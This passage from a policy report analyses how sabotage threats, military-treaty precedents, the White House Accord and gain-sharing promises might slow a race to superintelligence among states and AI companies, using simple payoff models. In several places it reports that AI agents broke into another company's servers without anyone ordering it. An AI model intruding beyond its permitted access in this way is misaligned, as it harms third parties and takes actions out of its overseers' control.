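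The argument starts from the premise that the first state to have superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might quickly develop weapons its rivals could not resist, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

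Other states therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project, and at present they have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers also have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Rivals could begin with minor sabotage and escalate, ultimately to missile strikes. A state that expects this has less reason to attempt such a project.

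In terms of the small model, MAIM is an attempt to make interference likely for a state that races and unlikely for one that doesn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They also want states to discuss their red lines, allow verification, and learn to tell a threatening project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

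A comparison with nuclear weapons in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests what the threat could add. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch and succeeds with probability π, in which case the attacker gains V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If launching a first strike involves no loss in itself, a failed strike brings retaliation with a loss of 100, and the chance of success is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 900 to justify launching. A state that waits avoids retaliation. In the paper's race to AGI, by contrast, nobody can retaliate, and one player's waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The threshold for going ahead therefore stays the same however bad the catastrophe would be. Preventive sabotage would change this, because it would penalize states that race and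 spare those that wait.

### Objections to the threat, and the replies

The first formula in this section depends on states sabotaging the right projects, and critics doubt that states could identify them reliably. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. They sabotage a harmless project, and China may retaliate. Officials can also miss a real advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms, which are harder to see than chips or buildings.

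Arnold also fears that each side might strike early because it expects the other to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals for communication and verification would reduce the danger. This is a fair reply if states would resort to sabotage anyway, but otherwise teaching them to prepare for it creates a new danger.

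Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists several ways the threat of sabotage is weaker than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and no single step obviously calls for sabotage. A victim may not know who attacked it, and a damaged project can move or rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker. That is true of a state deciding whether to race, but a saboteur that can stay anonymous can also attack a rival that is holding back, to gain an advantage, which makes holding back less safe.

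The two sides also disagree about whether a vague threat can deter. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar policy in the 2018 American nuclear posture review to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they may also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

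*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises an objection about the size of the penalty. As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, the objection is that a state loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having rivals destroy it.

This objection is strong in the small model too. Suppose that a fast developer doesn't lose 40 points when others interfere, but only drops to the 42.5 it would have had by holding back. If the chance of interference is 0.3, speeding up alone yields 0.7 × 53 + 0.3 × 42.5, or about 49.9 points. Even at a chance of 0.9 it yields about 43.6, still more than holding back, so interference deters a developer only if it leaves that developer worse off than holding back would have.

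In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat can be useful even if a determined state races anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. In the small model, having to give up 11 points for protection would be enough to make speeding up alone unattractive. But the threat deters much less once protection becomes cheap.

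David Abecassis of MIRI argues that AI research without humans could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines if necessary.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects with three alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI in this world as medium, lower than if governments leave developers mostly alone, because development would be slower. But they rate the risk of war as high. They also think this world is stable only while security at AI projects is strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. That range is narrow, and any developer that strengthens its security for ordinary reasons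 could move outside it.

Even people who expect sabotage to work would prefer other ways to restrain a rival, such as an agreement on limits before the rival deploys its system. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, delayed the country's nuclear programme without ending it. Mazarr's alternative to sabotage, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state that can survive losing the race has less reason to race or to attack the leader.

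*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines negotiated limits with the threat of sabotage. Its draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Members would verify compliance, put pressure on violators through measures such as sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt projects aimed at superintelligence. This resembles a conditional promise not to interfere. Because the limits are agreed, a state knows in advance what would provoke sabotage, and verification lets it show that it has complied.

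### What changes when the parties are companies

States threaten sabotage partly because no court can reliably enforce agreements between them. Companies are subject to courts, which punish sabotage. If OpenAI's staff broke into xAI's servers to stop a reckless training run, they could go to prison even if they were right about the danger. Few companies would take that risk openly, and sabotage can't deter much unless someone openly threatens it.

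A promise between companies not to sabotage one another therefore removes very little restraint on racing. It may not offer much reassurance either, since the developers most likely to break the law are also the least likely to keep their word. It also does not cover sabotage by governments, which are not parties to it, so an American developer that fears China's intelligence services has the same reason to hurry as before.

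Companies also have less motive for sabotage than states do. MAIM assumes that a state will risk a great deal to stop a rival because it fears for its own survival. A company that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, but its owners and employees can usually find something else to do. Those who fear a disaster can take their evidence to a government.

The choice between blanket and conditional promises matters more for lawful acts. Suppose chip and cloud suppliers promised to keep supplying every developer that met an agreement's safety terms, but reserved the right to cut off those that didn't. If a developer lost 40 points by being cut off, it would no longer gain from speeding up alone once doing so raised the chance of a cut-off by more than 26 percentage points. If it lost 80 points, the threshold would be about 13 percentage points. A developer that depends on scarce chips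 could easily lose that much.

The suppliers would need reliable evidence of a breach and a willingness to lose a major customer. Competition law might prevent them from acting together. A supplier that develops its own models would also have a conflict of interest, as OpenAI did when it decided whether to keep supplying Cursor.

Any non-interference promise should leave developers free to report a suspected breach to regulators and to sue over it. A report that prompts an investigation can slow a reckless rival by legal means. Rivals could misuse this exception by making baseless complaints, but regulators and courts are used to dealing with those.

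### The Accord's words on hacking

The White House Accord's clause on models that hack is the closest any existing agreement comes to a non-interference promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the clause matters because developers now connect frontier models to software tools and other computer systems rather than using them only to produce text or images.

The clause covers only unintended acts by models, not hostile acts by companies, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Cursor. Covering accidents is still useful, because existing law may not. Deliberate intrusion is already a crime, but computer-crime laws generally require intent, so they may not cover a company whose agents broke into a system without anyone's knowledge. According to The Western Journal, the Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law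 could close that gap for all developers, including those that haven't signed.

Fewer accidents would not necessarily mean less racing. Suppose each developer, whatever its speed, has a 0.05 chance of an intrusion by stray agents and loses 40 points if one occurs. If the clause prevented all intrusions, every developer would be 2 points better off on average, but the temptation would still be 10.5.

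The clause could reduce racing indirectly, because an accidental intrusion can look like an attack. Hugging Face didn't know at first who had broken into its servers in July. A frontier developer in the same position might blame a rival and cut it off, or decide that only getting ahead would keep it safe. The company whose agents were responsible could prevent that by promptly admitting responsibility, but the Accord does not require it to do so.

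## What treaties between states show about defence and non-aggression clauses

AI developers have signed too few agreements with one another to compare the effects of different clauses. States have signed hundreds of military treaties since 1815, with many combinations of promises, so scholars can check whether states that made one kind of promise fought less often than states that made another.

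Most research on these treaties is about war, and less is about arming, which is the closest thing states do to scaling AI. A treaty that makes its members safer might let them build fewer weapons, but it might also leave them free to build more. Evidence about attacks therefore doesn't settle how treaties affect arming.

### Five kinds of military promise

The main source is the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, or ATOP. Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002), in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944*, introduced it, and the version that the QoG Institute, a Swedish research centre, describes runs to 2018. An older and widely used list put each treaty in a single category, so a treaty with both a defence clause and a non-aggression clause counted only as a defence pact. ATOP records each promise separately and distinguishes five kinds:

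- Defence: to fight alongside a partner that someone attacks.
- Offence: to join a partner's war even if nobody attacked the partner.
- Neutrality: to stay out of a partner's war and give its enemy no help.
- Non-aggression: not to use force against the partner.
- Consultation: to confer or cooperate in a crisis that could lead to war.

A defence promise resembles a developer's response promise, and a non-aggression promise resembles a promise not to interfere.

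ATOP's coders require specific wording. A clause about perpetual friendship or respect for a partner's territory does not count as a promise of non-aggression, according to the QoG Institute's *Non-Aggression Obligation*. A general promise to join no coalition against a partner does not count as neutrality either, according to the institute's *Neutrality Obligation*. By these standards, the texts that AI companies have signed contain very little that would count as an obligation. The Paris Declaration's passage on a possible cooperation mechanism would be at most a weak promise to consult.

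### Whether defence promises deter attackers

In a 2003 study of potential attackers and targets in each year from 1816 to 1944, Ashley Leeds, one of the dataset's creators, found that states were less likely to start a dispute with a target that had defensive allies. They were more likely to start one if another state had promised to join their attack, or merely to stay neutral. A study that grouped all these treaties together as "alliances" could easily find no effect, because opposite effects can cancel out.

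The neutrality result parallels the way a blanket promise not to interfere can encourage a reckless developer.

Leeds and Jesse Johnson later studied defence pacts from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that states with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding is some evidence against moral hazard, since protected states apparently did not become more reckless on average.

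Some treaties may encourage recklessness even if the average treaty doesn't. Certain treaties oblige members to help an ally only if the other side started the fighting. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) compared these with treaties that lack this condition, and expected the unconditional promises to be more likely to make members aggressive. The same reasoning supports withdrawing protection from a developer that breaks an agreement's safety terms. But the condition in these treaties depends on who started the fighting, not on how fast a member had been arming, so they don't show whether the threat of losing protection would slow a build-up.

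Practical preparation also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study of disputes from 1816 to 2000, which Leeds also worked on. A state whose alliance required close military coordination in peacetime was 23 percent less likely to become a target than one whose alliance required little. For developers, the equivalent would be to agree before an attack which staff may use a rival's models, and to have those staff practise using them.

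Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, used a different method and found a less favourable result. They took ten-year windows between 1816 and 2000, recorded whether an alliance formed in the fifth year, and compared how often states came into conflict before and after. Up to 1945, new defensive alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars. After 1945, they were associated with fewer disputes but not fewer wars, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*. One explanation is that alliances frighten outsiders, who arm or form alliances of their own.

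Another explanation is that states look for allies when they expect trouble, so conflict may increase after an alliance forms without the alliance having caused it. Kenwick and his co-authors tried to correct for this, but they acknowledge that the problem remains and that they can't infer cause and effect.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding survives many of the changes Kenwick's team made to the research design. They argue that the one change that matters may suit a test of whether alliances are steps towards war, but not a test of deterrence. They also think alliances could have both effects.

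In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow used a formal model to reanalyse data from both sides of the debate and try to establish when each effect occurs. The evidence suggested that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have one. Frontier developers have hardly any history of deliberately attacking one another, so they seem closer to the states that alliances provoke. A provoked company would presumably scale faster, which is what the pact is meant to prevent. Applying a suggestive result about military alliances to companies is a stretch, but it is a reason to invite outsiders to join early.

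Researchers still disagree about whether defensive alliances deter conflict. In a 2026 course text, Williams ran a simple test on the ATOP data and found no significant relationship between defensive alliances and the start of conflicts. He attributes this to imprecise measures and suggests asking when alliances deter conflict rather than whether they do.

### Promises between allies not to fight

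Allies can also fight each other. *Allying for Peace* (Long, Nordstrom and Baek, 2007) examined every pair of allied states from 1816 to 2001 and measured how long each pair stayed at peace. It counted peace as over when each state had used military force against the other. This happened 135 times in 3,695 spells of alliance.

They scored each treaty from 0 to 3 for non-aggression, with a point each for promises not to use force, not to help the partner's enemies, and not to interfere in its domestic affairs. They scored military cooperation the same way. The table shows how much each clause changed the chance that a pair of states still at peace would start fighting in a given year, other things being equal. The right-hand column comes from a second model, which accounts for states not forming alliances at random. "Uncertain" marks results not statistically significant on their own.

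| Clause | Main model | Allowing for who forms alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Each non-aggression promise | −37% | −52% |
| Each form of military cooperation | −31% | −31% |
| Mediation or arbitration of disputes | −31% (uncertain) | −35% (uncertain) |
| A permanent organisation | +42% (uncertain) | +93% |
| A standing arbitration commission | +269% | +216% |

In the main model, all three non-aggression promises together lower the chance of fighting by 75 percent, but that chance is small to begin with. Pairs of allied states started fighting about once in every 430 years of alliance. If a pair without any promise had that average risk, it would have about a 4.6 percent chance of fighting within 20 years, and one promise would lower the chance to about 2.9 percent.

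States' circumstances affected their chance of fighting more than the clauses in their treaties did. Sharing a land border raised the yearly chance almost sevenfold. The model's estimates imply that two neighbours that have made all three promises are still about 70 percent more likely to fight than two distant allies that have made none.

Long and his co-authors suspect that states set up arbitration commissions when they already have serious quarrels, which the commissions then fail to settle. That would explain the surprising result for bodies meant to settle quarrels peacefully. In their 1939 pact, for example, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to settle disputes by friendly discussion or, if necessary, by arbitration commissions, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. The figure for arbitration commissions is therefore poor evidence against a standards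 body like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

A hidden friendship between states can have the opposite effect from a hidden quarrel and make a useless clause look effective. States that never meant to fight may promise non-aggression because they give up nothing by doing so. The second model corrects for which states form alliances, but not for which allies choose which clauses. Long and colleagues say they had no method for that.

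Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* describes research by Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast, who argue that states sign these pacts partly to show outsiders that a rivalry is over. If they are right, much of the peace came before the pact. Similarly, an AI developer that had already decided to slow down, perhaps because it was short of chips or worried about its own security, might readily sign a promise to do so and find it easy to keep.

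Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme, by contrast, see the pacts as a way to manage an ongoing rivalry. In a 2010 study of 75 pacts, they found that signatories were less likely to come into conflict, but that the effect weakened over time. They argue that the pacts deter conflict because a leader who breaks a public promise looks untrustworthy at home and abroad. Other scholars have found no effect on conflict, or even an increase. Scholars do not all define non-aggression pacts the same way, and some include treaties of friendship between newly independent countries in their samples.

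### When a promise of peace buys time to arm

States have signed only 29 treaties explicitly called non-aggression pacts, 22 of them between 1925 and 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of those and Nazi Germany six. Neither government accepted the borders left by the First World War.

A party may sign a non-interference promise to protect itself while it builds up its strength, as Germany did when it signed a ten-year declaration of non-aggression with Poland in January 1934. In 1933 Germany's army was still weak, and Hitler feared that other countries would attack before it was ready. That December the military settled on a larger armaments programme whose first phase would last until 1937. The declaration made Germany look more peaceful than it was and made it harder for its neighbours to unite against it while it rearmed. Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, doubted that peaceful relations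 would last five years, but he signed because he had little faith in his French allies and wanted time. Germany invaded in September 1939, five years and seven months after the signing.

A developer that planned to race could use a blanket promise not to interfere as cover, much as Germany used its declaration, which did not limit German rearmament. If the promise lapsed when a party scaled too fast, that party would at least lose this cover.

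### How often states keep their word

The small model's assumption that help arrives three times in four matches a well-known estimate. Leeds, Long and Sara Mitchell found in 2000 that allies kept their commitments about 75 percent of the time when war came. An earlier count by Alan Sabrosky had put the figure at 27 percent. Much of the difference arises because the 2000 study checked what each treaty required, and did not count an ally as breaking its commitment if it stayed out of a war it had never promised to join.

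Leeds, Long and Mitchell also found that allies rarely did more than their treaties required. If companies behave the same way, a developer under attack will get little help beyond what its agreements specify, and existing AI agreements specify almost none.

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a much lower estimate in a 2018 article that extended the period to 2003. They found that states honoured their commitments only about half the time, with a rate of 66 percent before the Second World War and 22 percent after it. If allies helped half the time, the temptation in the example with a 20-point attack would be about 13.6 points. If they helped 22 percent of the time, it would be 15.3 points, not far below the 16.6 points with no promise.

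These counts probably understate how reliable allies are. An attacker that expects a target's allies to fight will usually leave that target alone, so the most reliable promises are seldom tested, and wars disproportionately break out where the attacker expects the allies to stay out. This bias doesn't apply to accidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not select it according to who its allies were, and stray agents will test reliable and unreliable promises alike.

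### Whether protected states arm less

If a promise of protection slows AI developers, one would expect alliances between states to have slowed arming. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Paul Poast found in *Arms versus Democratic Allies* that states with democratic defence partners spent less on their armed forces, but found no such reduction for states whose partners were not democracies. They reason that democracies make more credible promises, and that a state will give up its own weapons only for help it expects to receive.

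Of the findings on treaties, this one gives the most reason to hope that response promises will slow racing. It also suggests that such a promise must be credible. Companies don't have elections, so they would need another way to make it credible, such as penalties for refusing to help, or staff and computing power set aside in advance. As with the studies of war, selection may explain part of the result. A country in a peaceful region may have both low military spending and democratic allies, without either causing the other.

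Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's 1966 article *An Economic Theory of Alliances* attributes allies' low defence spending to free-riding. When one member's forces deter an attack on the whole alliance, every member benefits whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. The largest member has the most to lose and ends up paying more than its share. In NATO in 1964, members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

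Small members of an alliance free ride by arming less because another member is heavily armed, which is not the kind of restraint that developers need. In an agreement between developers, members would be tempted to contribute too little to the shared emergency team, spare chips and warnings. A military budget pays for both protection and the ability to attack, so a fall in the total could reflect a cut to either. A developer's spending on security is separate from its spending on scaling, so it can cut one without cutting the other, though better models do help with defence.

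### Battleships and cruisers

States have sometimes limited arms directly, which is closer to a promise about the pace of AI development. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at enormous cost. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to scrap many of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. Britain and the United States could each keep 5 tons of battleships for every 3 tons Japan had. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

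The treaty's limits worked on battleships, which take years to build and are very hard to hide, so governments could check one another fairly easily. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships. It only required each cruiser to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. The tonnage limit was meant to keep cruisers small, but navies promptly began building right up to it, and most of the new cruisers were much bigger than the ones they already had.

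American and British negotiators failed to agree on limits for cruisers at Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, they and Japan limited the number and total tonnage of cruisers, which the Washington treaty of 1922 had not done. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded the permitted weight, which was harder for others to detect than an extra ship. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

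The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, and competition moved to cruisers. The treaty still reduced the scale of the race, because cruisers were cheaper and less powerful. Whether a limit on AI would also lead to a smaller race depends on what it leaves out. If developers capped the computing power for pretraining, they could move chips to reinforcement learning or to research on better algorithms, which might add as much capability as the pretraining runs they gave up and cost less.

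### Where companies differ from states

A contract between developers with clear duties and penalties might be more reliable than a treaty, because a company can't ignore a court ruling against it, as a sovereign state usually can. None of the texts developers have signed so far is such a contract, and a court might refuse to enforce one that broke competition law. Without a court, companies depend on reputation, as states do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet it still took part in every major agreement later that year, which suggests that reputation alone is a weak constraint.

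Company directors also answer to investors, who may demand speed or withdraw their money. Companies can end their rivalry by merging, which two hostile states would hardly consider. They compete for customers rather than territory, and a growing market can make both richer. This makes a deliberate attack less likely, and if attacks are rare, a clause that prevents a third of them prevents few.

Deterrence also requires an attacker that considers the consequences. The treaty studies cover governments that decided to threaten or use force. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and the prospect of retaliation would not have discouraged the agents.

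Arms and AI models also carry different dangers. More arms can in principle make war less likely by making it more damaging. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) re-examine this old idea in *Military Spending and War*. A faster training run has no comparable benefit if the main danger is an accident or a loss of control. A developer that matches a rival's build-up may therefore only add to the risk for both, even though a government might sensibly match a rival's arms.

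Another difficulty is that Long's team measured peace in decades, while a new generation of models can arrive within months. Nobody knows whether an effect that fades over the life of a treaty would last through one generation of models or ten. The handful of frontier developers is also far too few for the statistical comparisons that researchers can make across thousands of pairs of states.

For these reasons, the figures for treaties between states, 37 percent for a non-aggression promise and 23 percent for military coordination, should not be used to estimate what similar clauses would do between companies such as OpenAI and Google.

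The findings that apply best to companies depend on incentives they share with states. Allies did what their treaties specified and seldom more, and companies, which have lawyers to read each clause, will probably be at least as literal. States cut their own forces when they had allies they could trust, so a response promise might slow a developer that races out of fear, though not one that races for what it would gain by winning. When the treaty limited battleships but left room to build cruisers, states competed in cruisers instead. Developers could shift their competition much faster, because a shipyard needs years to build a new class of ship, while a company can assign its chips to a different kind of training within days.

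## Promises to share the gains or join the leader

Unlike promises of protection, a promise to share the gains reduces the prize for winning. If the loser receives part of the prize, losing is less bad, so developers have less reason to take risks to win.

### How large the share must be

Suppose that in the small model the winner gives a share s of its 100 points to the loser. If both developers hold back, each is as likely to pay as to collect, so each still expects 42.5 points. A developer that speeds up alone has an 80 percent chance of being the one that pays if there is no disaster, and it gets

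0.85 × (0.8 × (100 − 100s) + 0.2 × 100s) − 15 = 53 − 51s.

Once s exceeds about 0.21, this is less than 42.5 and the temptation is gone.

Sharing also helps a developer that holds back while its rival races. With a share s, holding back gives it 2 + 51s points. If it races too, each developer still gets 5 points, so holding back is better once s exceeds about 0.06. The table shows the payoffs when the winner gives up a quarter of the prize.

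| A developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 42.5 | 14.75 |
| Speed up | 40.25 | 5 |

Each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. A fine of 11 points could not achieve this, because a slow developer with a fast rival received nothing from it.

A share between 6 and 21 percent is less useful. Each developer would prefer to race while the other holds back, but would hold back if it knew the other was racing. Both may still end up racing. In the assurance game, where a single fast developer creates a 25 percent danger, even a small share helps. With a share of 10 percent, a developer needs to be only 47 percent confident that its rival will hold back, down from 67 percent, and a share above one-third removes the need for that confidence.

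All this assumes that the loser mainly misses out on money. If a developer fears a rival's victory as much as a disaster, so that it loses 100 points when the rival wins, the winner has to hand over more than 80 percent of the prize. Even that figure assumes that a payment would be some consolation, which seems doubtful if the developer thinks its rival will misuse the technology.

### Giving the money to the world

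*The Windfall Clause* (2019), the best-known sharing proposal, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits, defined as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money would not go to rivals. It would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm done by the AI that earned it.

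A contract would need something easier to check than "transformative breakthroughs". According to press reports cited in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 contract used a figure for a different purpose, defining AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

Companies are supposed to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a formal model of the proposal, points out that a windfall is unlikely for any one company, so signing commits little of its expected revenue. In the model, the pledge makes the race safer because the signatories compete for a smaller prize. The effect also depends on what the model calls donation enmity, which measures how poorly the chosen causes fit a company's own values. (Enmity between the rivals themselves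 plays a similar part in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.)

In the small model, a gift to the world has to exceed about 51 percent of the prize to remove the temptation, compared with 21 percent for a payment to the rival. The reason is that the 51s in the formula above has two parts:

- Giving away a share of one's own winnings takes 20.5s off the temptation, because a fast developer is more likely to win and therefore to pay.
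- Receiving a share of the rival's winnings takes off another 30.5s, because a developer that speeds up is less likely to be the one that collects.

Giving winnings to charity makes winning worth less, but unlike sharing them with a rival, it doesn't make losing worth more. The temptation falls from 10.5 points to about 5.4 if each developer gives a quarter of its winnings to charity, and disappears if each promises that quarter to its rival instead.

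The required gift also depends on why a developer values the causes. If it values money spent on them half as much as its own money, no matter who donates it, the required gift falls to about 41 percent, because a disaster would destroy something it cares about even when it loses the race. But if it values only its own donations, perhaps for the prestige, giving is less of a sacrifice, and even giving away the whole prize would not remove the temptation.

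The Windfall Clause does less to reduce racing than a payment between two developers, but these figures don't make it a bad idea. People outside the companies bear much of the danger, and a payment between developers gives them nothing.

### Whether the winner pays

If winners paid only three times in four, the promised share would have to rise from 21 to about 27 percent. This assumes every winner is equally likely to default, but a developer that breaks a promise to hold back would probably also break a promise to pay.

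If a fast winner keeps everything while a developer that held back and won still pays, speeding up alone yields 53 + 17s points, where s is the promised share. With a share of 21 percent, the temptation to speed up is 14.1 points, compared with 10.5 if there were no promise. The careful developer could refuse to pay a rival that sped up, but this only brings the temptation back to 10.5. If a court can enforce payment and only developers that held back may collect, a share of about 15 percent is enough to remove the temptation.

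When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI capped Microsoft's share of future profits at 100 times the investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that a cap removed the incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In late 2024, investors provided another $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company with no cap. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation now owns about a quarter of the shares. The cap ended before profits were large enough to test whether OpenAI would honour it.

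If competition law allowed it, developers could swap shares now instead of relying on a later payment. If each owned 21 percent of the other, the loser would already own part of the winner's gains. If only one developer held a stake, it would need to own about 34 percent of its rival before its own temptation disappeared. If the winner's AI were powerful enough to put the winner beyond the reach of courts, the shares might be no more enforceable than a promise.

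### Paying with technology

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that holds when nobody can enforce it. They consider two states competing to develop transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and imposes a lasting cost on the other. Under the bargain, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing TAI.

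Each state has some knowledge about basic AI, and the leader starts with more. In every period, a state can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of leading to TAI. Until one does, the leader gets the full value of knowledge that only it has, and the two states split the value of knowledge they both have.

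Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both stop cooperating for good. The leader is certain to reach TAI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research itself. The bargain also reduces accidents, because only one state is experimenting.

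Sharing technology can prevent a race where cash payments would fail. A leader that pays the laggard to stay out keeps its discoveries to itself, so the gap widens. The laggard may eventually fall so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, and the leader would then have no reason to continue them. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that and would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, including the first. A lump sum is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, so the leader still has a reason to share.

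Stafford and Trager find that cash payments can last when discoveries are rare, and that for some values of the model's parameters only cash works. Sharing technology has the clearest advantage over cash when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI (TAI) is probably far away. The case for sharing technology is therefore weaker if TAI is close, which is when people would worry most about a race.

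### Neither too close nor too far behind

The technology bargain also depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two, both sides keep the bargain. At three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect.

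The bargain occurs only when basic AI is moderately valuable and a great deal depends on who reaches TAI first. If basic AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. If it is worth too much, no gap between leader and laggard produces a bargain, because each side gains too much from its own research. High stakes make the bargain easier to reach. In the example, when the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader has too little to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap.

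The bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will hand over a discovery on a fixed schedule. But the leader may have bad luck and find nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating.

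Today's developers are hard to place on this scale because nobody can count their discoveries as one can in the model. Leading companies release competing AI systems within weeks of one another, so they may be too close for any of them to accept second place. A company also earns money from the discoveries it would give away, and if there are several laggards, it might have to share with all of them.

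### Whether sharing speeds up the laggard

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

The example is disputed. Dane Swango argues that the treaty was not meant as a trade, since the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that many countries refused to sign until the superpowers offered something in return. More seriously, some of the research they cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a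 weapons programme less likely, so help may be safer when it comes with an enforceable condition.

With AI, the laggard might benefit even more. A country can run a nuclear power station without learning how to build a bomb, but a better way to train models is useful for almost any model. In Stafford and Trager's model, every discovery shared moves the laggard closer to TAI. If the bargain collapses after ten exchanges, the two sides start racing with the same gap as before, but both are closer to TAI.

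A leader could instead let the laggard use its models over the internet without revealing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote. Such arrangements already exist between rivals. In December 2026, OpenAI reversed its plan to cut off access to its models for SpaceX's Cursor, now called Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The new agreement adds Astra and tightens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The announced terms don't require SpaceX to slow its own development.

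Access of this kind lowers the risk of helping a laggard catch up, because the laggard learns little about building models. But this also means the gap widens, and, as with cash payments, the leader can end the arrangement once it no longer fears a race.

### Who is entitled to a share

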